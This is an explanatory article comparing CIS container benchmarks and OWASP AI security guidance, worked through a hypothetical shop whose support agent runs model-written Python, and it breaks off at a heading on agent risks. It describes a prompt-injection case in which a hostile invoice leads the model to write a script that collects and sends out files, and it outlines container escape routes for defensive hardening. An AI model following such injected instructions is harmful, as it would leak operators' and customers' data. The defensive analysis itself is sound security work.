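# OWASP and CIS security guidance for containers that run AI workloads

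## What is an AI workload in a container, and what is a security benchmark?

A container is one or more processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of a machine. It still shares the machine's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files, devices and network connections. A container starts from an image, which packages an application with the libraries it needs, so the application runs the same way on a laptop and in a data centre. Docker builds images and runs them as containers on a single machine, called the host. Kubernetes schedules and manages containers across many machines. Its smallest unit, the pod, holds one or more containers.

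An AI workload is a program that trains or serves a model, or acts on a model's output. Many now run in containers. In late October 2026, Last Week in Cloud Native, a newsletter for people who run Kubernetes, covered new open-source tools for managing AI models and agents (*Week 44, Oct 26*, 2026). A week later it covered discussions of how to sandbox agents, which means limiting what the code they run can reach (*Week 45, Nov 2-8, 2026*, 2026).

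Two non-profits publish the checklists that operators most often use to secure these systems. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) writes configuration guides for products, including Docker and Kubernetes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) writes about application security, and in recent years has covered AI applications too. Operators have to combine the two, because CIS writes its container guides for containers in general, and OWASP covers containers as one topic among many.

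### How Linux isolates a container

A container runtime is the software that sets up a container's isolation and starts the container. Linux has no single container feature, so the runtime combines several kernel features, each of which restricts an ordinary process in a different way.

Namespaces limit what a process can see. The kernel can keep several views of each kind of system resource, and a process gets only the view that belongs to its own namespace. In a process namespace, the application is process number 1 and cannot list or stop processes outside. A mount namespace gives it its own file tree, taken from the image. A network namespace gives it its own addresses and ports, so ten containers on one host can all listen on port 80. A user namespace translates user numbers, so that root, the Unix administrator (user 0), inside the container corresponds to an ordinary user outside.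 Docker leaves user namespaces off by default, so root in a default Docker container is also user 0 on the host, and only the other restrictions limit what that user can do to the host.

Control groups limit the resources a process can use, such as memory and processor time, and the number of processes it can start. When a container exceeds its memory limit, the kernel kills a process inside it. Docker sets no memory or processor limit by default, so one container can use so much of either that others on the same host run short.

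Older Unix systems distinguished only between root, who could do everything, and everybody else. Linux splits root's privileges into about forty capabilities, such as opening low-numbered network ports or changing the owner of a file, and a process can hold some without the rest. Docker gives a container fourteen of them by default. It withholds SYS_ADMIN, a notoriously broad capability that includes the power to mount file systems. An operator who starts a container in "privileged" mode gives it every capability and access to the host's devices.

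The last feature, seccomp, filters the requests a program makes to the kernel. These requests are named system calls, and a program needs them to do things like open a file or send data. With seccomp, the kernel runs a small filter on each call before acting on it. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls. Kubernetes applies no filter unless the settings of the pod or the machine request one. One limit that matters for AI is that the filter can check the number that identifies the call and its plain numeric arguments, but cannot follow a pointer to data elsewhere in memory.

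All of these features are part of the kernel they protect. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who breaks it still has to get through the layer underneath, but a container has no second layer. The Dirty Pipe flaw of 2022, for example, was a bug in how Linux handled pipes, a basic channel between programs. It let any process overwrite the in-memory copy of a file that it was only allowed to read. Containers started from the same image share those copies, so a process in one container could alter a program that another was about to run. The attack required no capability and used ordinary system calls that Docker's default filter allows. Security engineers call it a container escape when someone inside a container gains access to the host or to other containers.

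### What sets AI containers apart from a web service

AI containers come in three kinds. A training job reads a dataset, adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for hours or weeks, saves copies along the way and then stops. An inference server loads finished weights and uses them to answer requests until it is shut down. An agent is a program in which a model chooses actions. The agents that matter most for container security execute code, with the model writing a script and a container running it.

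Training jobs and inference servers usually need a graphics processor (GPU), and GPU access weakens the isolation described in the previous paragraphs. The runtime has to give the container access to the GPU's device files and add the driver's libraries, while the driver's core runs in the host's kernel. Processes send commands to the driver through a general-purpose system call named ioctl, and much of the commands' content sits in memory that a seccomp filter cannot read. Every GPU container can therefore reach a large body of privileged vendor code that an ordinary web service never uses. Control groups also help less than usual, because the ordinary memory limit covers the host's memory but not the GPU's.

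These two kinds of container also load very large files at run time. A model with 30 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. Teams rarely build a file that large into an image, so the container downloads it at start or reads it from a storage volume. A scanner that inspects images before deployment therefore never examines the file, which is a risk because some model file formats can carry executable code.

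A container that runs an agent's code often needs no GPU or model weights, and from outside it may look like an ordinary container. It is unusual because nobody knows in advance which program it will run, since that depends on text the model received a second earlier.

Web services also take text from strangers, and attackers have long hidden commands in it, as in database injection. Programmers can reliably prevent database injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent fix, because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text. Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data and that the model follows as an instruction, and no known method prevents it reliably. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, says in the announcement of its latest edition (OWASP GenAI Security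 Project, 2026) that security teams should assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and should put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do. For an agent that executes code, the container is one of the few places where an operator can enforce such limits.

### Two publishers and four kinds of document

CIS describes its Benchmarks as more than 100 vendor-neutral configuration guides, which volunteers write by consensus. For the first Docker edition, which covered Docker 1.6, CIS worked with people from Docker, VMware, Rakuten and two other companies, and the group agreed on more than 80 recommendations, according to *Announcing CIS Benchmark for Docker 1.6*. Anyone can download the guides for free for non-commercial use, but CIS-CAT Pro, the scanner that checks a machine against them, is for members. Because the guides depend on volunteers, CIS (2025) announced in August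 2025 that it would archive those for Zoom, Check Point firewalls and Juniper equipment that October unless new experts came forward.

OWASP is an open community best known for its Top 10 list of web application risks. Several OWASP groups work on AI. The GenAI Security Project publishes ranked lists of risks for language-model applications and for agents. A separate team, founded by Jim Manico, maintains the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). In 2026, OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated document on enforcing limits on agents while they run.

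People tend to call all of these publications "standards" or "benchmarks". This causes trouble because a team can fully satisfy one kind of document without learning whether it satisfies another.

A *configuration benchmark* lists recommended settings for one product, each with a way to check it and a way to fix it. These benchmarks are unrelated to the tests that rank AI models by ability. Under one item in the Kubernetes Benchmark, for example, only the owner of a particular file on the machine that controls the cluster should be able to read or change it. In *Scanning Kubernetes infrastructure against CIS Benchmark with Wazuh*, the security software vendor Wazuh automated checks for 77 such requirements. Its tool marks each one as passed, failed or not applicable.

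The Docker Benchmark is precise but narrow. It covers the host, Docker's background service, images and running containers, according to *CIS Benchmark*, a page of Docker's documentation. Docker offers hardened images that it labels CIS-compliant, but the label refers only to the section on images, so it doesn't mean that a container is secure. Docker points out that compliance with the other sections depends on how the customer runs the images. Even in the image section, the images miss one control, which requires a signing feature that Docker has since retired.

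The CIS Controls, separate from the Benchmarks, are a prioritised list of security practices for a whole organisation. According to CIS (2021), by June 2021 it had mapped the recommendations in its Docker Benchmark to version 8 of the Controls, so an auditor can trace a single Docker setting to the general practice it supports. In spring 2026 CIS added three companion guides that apply the Controls to AI. According to CIS's *Blog Feed*, they cover models, agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools.

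A *ranked risk list*, such as an OWASP Top 10, shows developers what tends to go wrong. It is not a test that anyone can pass or fail. Its authority depends on how OWASP ranks the risks, and the 2026 list for language-model applications uses a better method than its predecessors. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, the team checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. That is better evidence than a vote, though it leaves out incidents that never became known.

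A *verification standard* turns risks into requirements that a tester can check. AISVS 1.0 has 191 of them in twelve chapters, one of which covers infrastructure, configuration and deployment. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2. One requirement reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can check whether a schedule exists, but the requirement doesn't specify how often credentials must rotate, so a team that replaces them once a year would pass along with one that does so every hour. CIS can be more exact because it writes for one product at a time. OWASP keeps AISVS vendor-neutral,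 which leaves some judgement to the tester, and provides a companion wiki with suggested checks for every requirement.

The table gives the editions that matter most for AI containers.

| Document | Kind | Edition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Docker Benchmark | Configuration benchmark | 1.8.0, for Docker Server 28 | July 2025 |
| CIS Kubernetes Benchmark | Configuration benchmark | 2.0.1, for Kubernetes 1.34 and 1.35 | May 2026 |
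| CIS companion guides for AI | Organisation-wide controls | Three guides | April 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ranked risk list | 2026 | Announced 2 September 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Ranked risk list | First edition | 9 December 2025 |
| OWASP AISVS | Verification standard | 1.0 | No date on the project's page |

The date for the agentic list is less firm than some of the others because it comes from *OWASP*, an unsigned web profile of the organisation. CIS updates the Docker Benchmark slowly. CIS (2024) dated edition 1.7.0 to 25 July 2024, a year before 1.8.0, which CIS's *Docker* download page lists as the recent version. The Kubernetes Benchmark has changed faster. CIS (2026) announced version 2.0.0 in its May 2026 update, with revised checks and fixes for 23 recommendations, and CIS (2026) announced 2.0.1 in its June update. CIS has issued more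 Benchmark updates since then, most recently on 11 September and 6 October 2026, so anyone planning an audit should check for a later edition before starting. OWASP is drafting AISVS 1.01.

### An example: the customer-support agent

A hypothetical online shop runs a customer-support agent in three containers on one host with one GPU, which is a common arrangement.

The web gateway is the only container that customers can reach. It checks who they are, looks up their orders with a password for the shop's database, and passes messages between the other two containers. The inference server holds an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anybody can download. The server fetches the model's 30 billion weights in a 60-gigabyte file when it starts, and it is the only container with access to the GPU. The Python container runs short scripts that the model writes.

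Suppose a customer asks what refund to expect for returning two of five items bought with a 15 per cent voucher. The gateway sends the question and the order history to the inference server. The model returns a few lines of Python, which the gateway sends to the Python container to run. The result goes back to the model, which writes the answer. Customers may also attach documents, such as a photographed receipt or a PDF invoice, and the gateway adds their text to the model's input, so an attacker can put instructions in an invoice as easily as in a message.

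The Docker Benchmark applies if the shop runs all this with Docker alone, and the Kubernetes Benchmark applies if it uses three pods on one Kubernetes machine. If its engineers keep the default settings everywhere and add only what the inference server needs to use the GPU, the Python container has no memory limit, runs its scripts as root unless the image specifies another user, and can open connections to the internet. It also shares a kernel with the gateway, which holds the database password.

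## What do the CIS container benchmarks require?

The CIS Docker Benchmark has recommendations for two of the weaknesses in the shop's default setup, the missing memory limit and the scripts that run as root. It has none on connections from a container to the internet, and all of its advice assumes that containers share the host's kernel. Every recommendation has the same parts, so one worked example shows how to read the rest.

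### One recommendation in full

Item 5.11 is titled "Ensure that the memory usage for containers is limited". The text below follows edition 1.7.0, which CIS (2024) wrote for Docker 26. Edition 1.8.0 uses the same item numbers in this part of the document.

Beside the title CIS puts the word "Manual", which means that a person has to judge the result, and below it the profile, Level 1. A short description explains what the setting does. The rationale gives the reason for it: a container can by default use all of the host's memory, so one container can stop the others from working. Then comes the audit, a command that shows whether the machine complies. CIS's version checks every container on the host. For a single container named python-runner it comes down to this:

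```
docker inspect --format '{{ .HostConfig.Memory }}' python-runner
```

If the command prints 0, the container has no limit. Any other number is the limit in bytes. The remediation is to start the container again with only as much memory as it needs, for example:

```
docker run --detach --memory 256m shop/python-runner
```

The audit command now prints 268435456, which is 256 megabytes. The entry also lists the default value and links to Docker's documentation. The default is no limit, so a container fails the check unless someone sets one.

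The entry's impact statement and its mapping to the CIS Controls are weaker. The impact statement should tell operators what problems following the advice might cause, but for 5.11 CIS describes what happens to people who ignore it. It leaves out the real drawback of setting a limit, which is that the kernel kills a process when the container exceeds it. CIS also maps the memory limit to Safeguard 3.12, on separating data by sensitivity, and the connection is hard to see. An auditor who uses these mappings to trace settings to general practices should read them with some suspicion.

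The audit also accepts any value other than 0. A 500 GB limit on a host with 64 GB of memory would pass but provide no protection, so CIS has good reason to want a person to check the value.

### Two levels and two kinds of check

CIS describes Level 1 as practical settings that bring a clear security benefit with acceptable drawbacks. Level 2 is for environments where "security is paramount", and its settings may make the software slower or less useful. Level 2 adds to Level 1 rather than replacing it. These levels are unrelated to those in OWASP's AISVS, where Level 2 is the normal target for a production system.

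Edition 1.8.0 of the CIS Docker Benchmark has 78 recommendations at Level 1 and 31 at Level 2, going by the item counts in Tenable's *CIS Docker v1.8.0 L1 OS Linux* (2025) and *CIS Docker v1.8.0 L2 OS Linux* (2025). Tenable sells vulnerability scanners and converts each CIS edition into files its scanner can run. Another profile applies only to users of Swarm, Docker's system for running containers on several machines.

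CIS labels a recommendation "Automated" only if a tool can determine pass or fail on its own. In edition 1.7.0, 23 of the 117 recommendations have that label, and all 23 concern either logging rules or the ownership and permissions of Docker's own files. All 32 recommendations on running containers are manual, although nearly all of them include a command as exact as the one above. For example, a command can show that a container has the NET_RAW capability, but a person has to determine whether the application needs it.

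The part of the document that a tool can score without human judgement does the least to restrain an attacker inside a container.

### Host, daemon, images and operations

The host part has 20 recommendations. One is to keep the directory where Docker stores images and container files on a separate disk partition, because a full disk can stop both Docker and the host. An inference server that downloads 60 gigabytes of weights into its own file system adds them to that directory. Another recommendation is to check who belongs to the "docker" group, since any member can start a container with the host's whole file system inside it, and so has the powers of root. Sixteen more are to set logging rules for Docker's programs and settings files, which block nothing but leave a record for investigators. The last two are to harden the operating system and keep Docker up to date. Hardening the operating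 system is a large job in itself, and CIS has separate Benchmarks for it.

The next part covers the daemon, the background service that builds and starts containers. The daemon normally runs as root, so whoever controls it controls the host. According to Tenable, the Level 1 recommendations include running the daemon as an ordinary user if possible, requiring certificates from anyone who connects to it over a network, and restricting traffic between containers on Docker's default network. The shop's three containers all communicate over that network by default, so the shop would have to put those that need to communicate on a network of their own.

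CIS puts user namespaces, which map root inside a container to an ordinary user on the host, at Level 2 because they can cause file ownership problems on storage that containers share with the host. A team can therefore meet all of Level 1 while root in its containers remains user 0 on the host. A custom seccomp filter is also at Level 2, according to Tenable.

Edition 1.8.0 added one daemon recommendation, a check that Docker doesn't use the devicemapper storage driver. An older recommendation makes the same check for the aufs driver. Docker had dropped both drivers by version 25, so nobody running Docker 28, the version this edition covers, can fail either check. The addition also raised the numbers of the daemon recommendations after it by one, so user namespaces moved from 2.9 to 2.10. Audit reports based on older editions therefore number these recommendations differently.

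Another 24 recommendations cover the ownership and permissions of Docker's configuration files, certificates and sockets. They are meant to stop ordinary users on the host from modifying files that the daemon relies on.

CIS makes 12 recommendations for container images. An image should name a user other than root, start from a trusted base, contain no unnecessary software, and hold no passwords. For example, anybody who obtains the gateway's image can read the shop's database password if the build file put it there. Operators should scan images often and rebuild them with security patches, though CIS warns that some scanners judge software by its version label and can be wrong. CIS also prefers the build instruction COPY to ADD, because ADD can fetch an unscanned file from the internet. Model weights raise the same concern, but CIS applies it only to building an image, and none of the 12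 recommendations covers files that a container downloads after it starts.

The operations part makes only two recommendations, to keep old images and old containers from piling up on a host. CIS describes most of that part as reminders to extend existing policies to containers.

### What the runtime settings block

Operators can meet most of the 32 runtime recommendations by keeping Docker's defaults. For example, Docker doesn't run a container in privileged mode or share the host's network with it unless an operator requests it. Others require protections that Docker leaves off. With default settings, the shop's Python container fails the recommendations to limit memory, processor share and the number of processes, to make the file system read-only, to block new privileges and to drop the NET_RAW capability.

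Item 5.5 rules out privileged mode. An attacker inside a privileged container can use its access to the host's devices to mount the host's disk and edit the host's files, for example to add a login key for root. This doesn't require a kernel flaw.

Programs send commands to the Docker daemon through a socket file named docker.sock. Operators sometimes make that file available inside a container, for example so that an agent's gateway can start a fresh container for each script. Any process that can reach the socket can then tell Docker to start a container with the host's file system inside it, which gives the process full control of the host. Item 5.32 prohibits making the socket available inside containers, and item 5.6 does the same for sensitive host directories, such as the one that holds system settings.

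*Shared host namespaces.* Docker can let a container use one of the host's namespaces instead of a private one. With the host's network namespace (item 5.10), a process in the container can reach services meant only for programs on the host, and CIS warns that it could even shut the host down that way. With the host's process namespace (5.16), it can see the host's processes and may be able to kill them. With the host's namespace for communication between processes (5.17), an attacker can read data that other programs exchange through shared memory. Item 5.21 covers the namespace for the hostname.

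The title of item 5.31 requires that containers do not share the host's user namespace, although CIS notes in the same entry that they all do by default. The audit command checks only for an explicit request to share it, and a default container has none. The shop's Python container would therefore pass 5.31 even though its root user is also root on the host. Only following the Level 2 item on the daemon would change that.

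*Capabilities.* Item 5.4 advises removing every capability and adding back the few that the application needs. CIS singles out NET_RAW, one of the fourteen that Docker grants by default, because it lets a process forge network packets. On Docker's default network, forged packets can make other containers send their traffic to the attacker's container. In the shop, a hostile script could use this to read customers' messages on their way from the gateway to the inference server. Operators can also add more dangerous capabilities, such as SYS_ADMIN, which comes close to privileged mode.

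*Seccomp and AppArmor.* Docker applies its seccomp filter by default, and under item 5.22, operators should leave it on. The filter blocks rarely used kernel functions so that an attacker can't exploit flaws in them. For example, it stops an ordinary process from creating a new user namespace, where the process could act as an administrator and reach kernel code it could not otherwise use. Item 5.2 covers AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts individual programs by name, including which files they may write and whether they may mount anything. Docker's default AppArmor profile protects the special files through which a process could change the kernel's settings. Ubuntu and Debian provide AppArmor. Red Hat's systems use SELinux for a similar purpose, and CIS puts SELinux at Level 2.

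*New privileges.* On Linux, some programs, such as the command for changing a password, run as root no matter who starts them. An attacker who is an ordinary user in a container can become root by exploiting a flaw in such a program. Under item 5.26, the operator sets a flag that makes the kernel ignore this special permission to run as root for the container's processes and everything they start. The flag matters most in a container that runs as an ordinary user, because otherwise the attacker is already root.

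*A writable file system.* Attackers who get into a container often replace a program or leave a tool behind for later. Item 5.13 makes the container's file system read-only, so the operator must name the places where the application may write, such as a temporary directory held in memory. The shop could easily do this with its Python container, since a refund calculation doesn't need to save anything. The setting makes tampering harder but doesn't stop hostile code from running, because Python will run a script from a temporary directory or one that exists only in memory.

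*Memory and process limits.* A script can also attack by using up the machine's resources. A fork bomb, which one short command can launch, keeps starting copies of itself until the machine can start nothing else. Item 5.29 calls for a cap on the number of processes, and CIS gives 100 as an example. Together with the memory limit, this cap protects the gateway and the inference server from runaway scripts, which a model can write by mistake even without an attacker.

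Some of the remaining runtime items concern the network. Under item 5.14, operators should open a container's port on one chosen network address, because Docker otherwise opens it on all of the host's addresses. An engineer who publishes the inference server's port for a quick test can expose the server to the internet this way. Under item 5.8, operators should not use ports below 1024. Web traffic arrives on ports 80 and 443, so CIS tells operators of web front ends to record an exception, and the shop's gateway would need one. The inference server also needs an exception, because it uses a GPU and item 5.18 advises against giving a container direct access to the host's devices.

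These network items all concern traffic into a container or between containers. CIS states in the entry for 5.14 that Docker containers can connect to the outside world by default, and the benchmark contains no recommendation to change this default.

### The Kubernetes Benchmark

A Kubernetes cluster consists of a control plane, which makes decisions, and worker nodes, the machines that run the pods. Edition 2.0.1 of the CIS Kubernetes benchmark has roughly 130 recommendations. Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v2.0.1 L1 Master Node* (2026), a file for the machine that runs the control plane, covers most of them, 93 items by Tenable's count.

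Many of these cover the steps in handling a request. When an engineer at the shop asks the cluster to start the Python pod, the request goes to the API server, the program that receives all commands to Kubernetes. The API server first checks who sent the request. CIS wants it to reject anonymous requests and fixed passwords from a plain text file, which stay valid until someone edits the file and restarts the server. Next, the server checks whether this person may start pods. CIS prohibits the "AlwaysAllow" mode and requires role-based access control, in which administrators grant each person or program a list of permitted actions.

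An approved request then passes through admission plugins, which can still reject or change it. CIS calls for one named AlwaysPullImages, which makes the node check the pod owner's credentials each time a pod uses an image. Otherwise, a pod can use any private image the node has already downloaded, even if the pod's owner has no right to it.

The API server finally records the new pod in etcd, the cluster's database. Etcd also holds the cluster's secrets, such as the shop's database password, so anyone who can read its files could read them all. Tenable lists items that block other users from etcd's directory, protect its connections with certificates and encrypt the data it stores. The API server should also keep request logs for 30 days or as appropriate. Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v2.0.1 L2 Master Node* (2026) includes a Level 2 item for a logging policy that covers the key security concerns.

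On each worker node, a program called the kubelet takes instructions from the API server and starts the containers. The kubelet can run commands inside any container on its node, so CIS recommends that it also reject anonymous requests. The worker recommendations cover the kubelet's settings and the ownership and permissions of files on the node. Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v2.0.1 L1 Worker Node* (2026) lists 25 items, including rules that root should own the kubelet's service file and that other users should not be able to read the kubelet's credentials. Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v2.0.1 L2 Worker Node* (2026) adds one Level 2 recommendation, on capturing enough events.

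The policy part begins with permissions inside the cluster. JupiterOne's *Level Up Kubernetes Security with Our New Rule Pack*, a vendor's account of edition 1.11.1, describes 13 recommendations on these permissions. They discourage granting the all-powerful cluster-admin role, wildcard permissions, and the right to act as another user. These permissions matter for containers because Kubernetes by default places a credential in every pod, which programs in the pod can use to access the API server. If the shop's engineers give broad permissions to the account that the Python pod uses, a hostile script in that pod inherits them and can use them to start a privileged pod. CIS has therefore long advised withholding the credential from pods that don't need it.

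For pod security, the CIS Kubernetes Benchmark checks whether the cluster would refuse a dangerous pod, whereas the Docker Benchmark checks containers that are already running. ARMO's *C-0193* reproduces the wording of earlier editions on privileged containers, which said that the cluster should have at least one admission policy that doesn't permit them, and a separate policy, open to few users, for any it needs. JupiterOne describes similar items on sharing host namespaces and on the NET_RAW capability. Kubernetes has a built-in way to meet most of these items. An administrator labels a namespace (a group of pods, not the kernel feature of the same name) with a security standard, and the API server enforces it.

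By default, any pod in a Kubernetes cluster can connect to any other pod and to the internet. A network policy can limit incoming traffic, outgoing traffic, or both. Tenable lists a Level 2 recommendation that every namespace should have network policies. This is the only item in either Benchmark that points operators to a tool that can restrict outgoing traffic, but a policy that limits only incoming traffic would satisfy it.

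*Secrets.* Under two more Level 2 items, operators should give pods their passwords as files rather than environment variables, and consider storing them in a dedicated system outside the cluster. Environment variables leak more easily because a program passes them to every program it starts, and many applications print them in error reports. If the gateway ran a model's script itself, the script could read the database password from the gateway's environment variables.

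The two Benchmarks rate some of the same protections differently.

| Protection | Docker Benchmark 1.8.0 | Kubernetes Benchmark 2.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Container runs as a user other than root | Level 1 (4.1) | Level 2 (5.2.7) |
| Container has only the capabilities it needs | Level 1 (5.4) | Level 2 (5.2.9) |
| Default seccomp filter is on | Level 1 (5.22) | Level 2 (5.6.2) |
| Operator restricts traffic between containers | Level 1 (2.2) | Level 2 (5.3.2) |

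If the shop moves its three containers from Docker to Kubernetes and aims for Level 1 on both, it can still comply while the Python container runs as root, with no seccomp filter and an open path to the gateway. The gap is widest for seccomp, because Docker turns its filter on by default and Kubernetes does not. Operators who run model-generated code in a Kubernetes container should treat these four Level 2 items as mandatory.

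### Separate editions for managed services

Many companies rent Kubernetes from a cloud provider, which runs the control plane. Customers cannot see or change the API server's settings, so much of the general Benchmark doesn't apply, and CIS writes separate editions for these services. In June 2026, CIS announced version 2.0.0 for Microsoft's service (AKS), with more than 40 recommendations, and version 2.0.0 for Amazon's (EKS). It also announced a first edition for EKS Auto Mode, in which Amazon manages the worker nodes too. CIS (2025) listed version 1.8.0 for Google's service (GKE) in July 2025, and CIS (2026) listed version 1.9.0 for Red Hat's OpenShift in January 2026.

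The editions also cover different versions of Kubernetes. The June edition for AKS covers versions 1.32 to 1.34, while the ones for EKS and for Kubernetes in general cover 1.34 and 1.35. A company that uses two cloud providers may have to follow two lists that differ in content as well as numbering.

### How operators measure compliance

Four tools do most of the checking. CIS offers its own tool, CIS-CAT Pro, for Docker 1.8.0 to paying members. Docker publishes docker-bench-security, a free script that runs on the host and prints a result for each item. Aqua Security makes the other two, both free: kube-bench, which inspects the settings and files of Kubernetes machines, and Trivy, a general scanner that can also check a cluster. *How to assess CIS compliance*, a guide by Ubuntu's maker, Canonical, for its own version of Kubernetes, recommends kube-bench. Canonical doesn't expect anyone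 to apply every recommendation, because doing so would reduce compatibility or performance, and it leaves the choice to each administrator.

A free scanner may test an old edition. Docker's script was still based on edition 1.6.0 almost a year after 1.8.0 came out, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Docker Bench for Security*, a copy of the project's description from June 2026. In September 2025, an outside contributor proposed adding the new storage check and a stricter test of restart rules (Arcelone, 2025, *Cis v1.8.0*). One of the project's collaborators replied in November that he had lost his permission to merge changes and didn't know who still had it. The proposal was still open in June 2026.

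The delay does limited harm for Docker because the Benchmark changed so little between the two editions. More seriously, another user in the same discussion pointed out that the script's check on logging access to the Docker socket looks at the wrong file, a service definition with a nearly identical name. A host could pass without recording who used the socket.

For Kubernetes the gap can be much wider. Kubermatic's *Benchmark on Kubernetes 1.33 with KubeOne 1.11.2* describes how the vendor used Trivy to assess a Kubernetes 1.33 cluster against the CIS edition for Kubernetes 1.23, which is ten versions older. Kubernetes removed PodSecurityPolicy, one of its main pod security features, in version 1.25, so some advice in the older edition no longer applies to the newer cluster. Kube-bench selects an edition to match the cluster's version, but falls back to an older one if it has no tests for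 that version. A compliance report should always name the edition, because without it readers have little reason to trust the score.

The scanners also automate manual items. Docker describes all of its script's tests as automated, although CIS considers that most of the items need a person to settle them. For the memory limit, the script can only do what the audit command does and look for a number other than 0.

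When docker-bench-security runs as a container, it needs the host's network, process and user namespaces and access to the Docker socket. It therefore violates items 5.10, 5.16, 5.31 and 5.32, which are among the items it checks. Docker acknowledges that it runs "with a lot of privilege". Docker's instructions make the socket file read-only, but a process can still send commands through a read-only socket. Running the script directly on the host avoids the extra container.

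The "CIS-compliant" label on Docker's hardened images covers only the benchmark's part on images and build files, which has 12 of the 109 recommendations in edition 1.8.0, not counting Swarm. The label is therefore a narrower claim than a scanner's score. In the shop, it would settle the question of the Python container's default user, but not the questions about its limits, capabilities and network.

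### What CIS has published for AI

The Docker and Kubernetes Benchmarks contain no recommendations specific to AI. None of the 117 recommendation titles in Docker edition 1.7.0 mentions a model, a GPU or an agent. By Tenable's counts, edition 1.8.0 has one more recommendation than its predecessor had outside the Swarm section, and it concerns the storage driver. CIS describes version 2.0.1 of the Kubernetes Benchmark as adding support for two new Kubernetes versions, and the Level 2 list has nothing on AI. Neither the July update notice (CIS, 2026) nor the August one (CIS, 2026) lists a new edition of either Benchmark. The closest guidance is a recommendation in the GKE edition to consider a sandbox for untrusted workloads, which was included for other reasons.

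CIS gives its AI advice in the three companion guides to the CIS Controls, not in the container benchmarks. The Controls cover practices such as keeping a software inventory or reviewing who has access, so the guides are more general than rules for Docker settings. In the shop, the guide on language models applies to the inference server, and the guide on agents applies to the Python container and the gateway, which holds the password. The guide on the Model Context Protocol would apply only if the shop used that protocol to connect its agent to outside tools.

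The Controls cover containers mainly through Safeguard 16.7, which tells organisations to use standard hardening templates for application infrastructure, such as cloud containers. A Benchmark is one such template. Safeguard 13.4 adds the filtering of traffic between parts of a network. CIS does not expect either safeguard of organisations in its most basic group, which includes many small businesses. A company that starts from one of the AI guides therefore still needs the Docker or Kubernetes Benchmark to learn how to configure a container, and those Benchmarks have the gaps described above.

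CIS also offers Hardened Images, which are ready-made virtual machines for cloud platforms, with an operating system that CIS has already configured to match one of its Benchmarks. They are a different product from Docker's hardened images, and some are GPU-ready. A GPU-ready image saves a team from having to harden a GPU machine itself and largely takes care of the Docker Benchmark's item on hardening the host. It doesn't change how anyone starts a container on that machine, so if the shop moved to one and kept its default settings, the Python container would still run as root with no memory limit.

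## What does OWASP's AI guidance ask of containers?

OWASP's AI guidance starts from what can go wrong when software acts on a model's output, whereas each CIS benchmark covers the settings of one product. Most of the OWASP guidance therefore concerns the application, and operators have to work out which parts apply to the container. The relevant advice is in OWASP's two Top 10 lists for AI, AISVS, the AI Exchange website, and an older set of rules for Docker.

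### Ten risks for language-model applications

OWASP published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media lists the risks in this order:

| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text that reaches the model as data changes its behaviour |
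| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals passwords, customer records or other confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task requires |
| 4 | Supply chain | Someone tampers with a model, dataset or library from outside |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Manipulated data or weights change how the model behaves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Users can demand unlimited computation |
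| 7 | Misinformation | People or programs act on a false but credible answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users obtain instructions meant only for the model |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers plant or extract data through the index a model searches |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Another program acts on the model's output without checking it |

Container settings have no effect on some of these risks. Hardening a container does not stop a model from miscalculating a refund, for example. The mitigations for excessive agency, supply chain risks, unbounded consumption and improper output handling do apply to the container.

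Prompt injection also matters here, because OWASP follows the principle, stated by Steve Wilson in the list's announcement, that AI will sometimes be fooled. It advises developers to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. Suppose a malicious invoice leads the shop's model to write a script that collects every file it can find and sends them to an outside address. A filter on incoming text would have to recognise each such invoice as hostile, and attackers will vary the wording. If the Python container has no route to the internet, the script can't send the files out, whatever the invoice says.

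*Excessive agency* rose from sixth place to third. OWASP traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Its main mitigations are to give a model fewer tools, and to give each tool fewer functions and permissions. The shop's model has only one tool, but that tool runs any Python program, so reducing the number of tools doesn't help. The shop could replace it with a fixed function that takes the returned items and the voucher percentage and calculates the refund. If it wants to keep the flexibility of Python, the container has to limit what the code can do.

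According to SC Media, OWASP's *supply chain* risks cover software libraries as well as third-party models, training data, adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) and model files. Attackers could tamper with or replace any of these. If the shop's inference server accepts whatever file is at the download address, an attacker who replaces that file puts a new model into production without changing the shop's code or image. The shop can prevent this by requesting one exact version and comparing the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with a value recorded earlier.

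*Unbounded consumption* moved from tenth place to sixth. Attackers can use it to make a service unavailable, run up its owner's bill, or copy a model by collecting enough of its answers. OWASP recommends a quota on requests from any one source. The memory and processor limits that CIS recommends can't replace a quota, because an inference server can stay within both while one customer's long requests keep the GPU busy. The shop should set the quota at the gateway, which can identify each customer. In the same entry, OWASP also suggests a sandbox that limits access to the network, internal services and APIs, to make it harder for an attacker to send data out.

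*Improper output handling* fell from fifth place to tenth. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's glossary, defines it as model output reaching an interpreter without validation. An interpreter here can be a browser, a command line or a programming language. The gateway applies an old, reliable fix for browsers by encoding the model's answer so that any script in it appears as text. But the shop also passes output to Python on purpose, and no simple check can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The low rank should not reassure anyone who runs model-written code, because OWASP ranks risks for language-model applications in general, and many never run code.

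### Ten risks for agents

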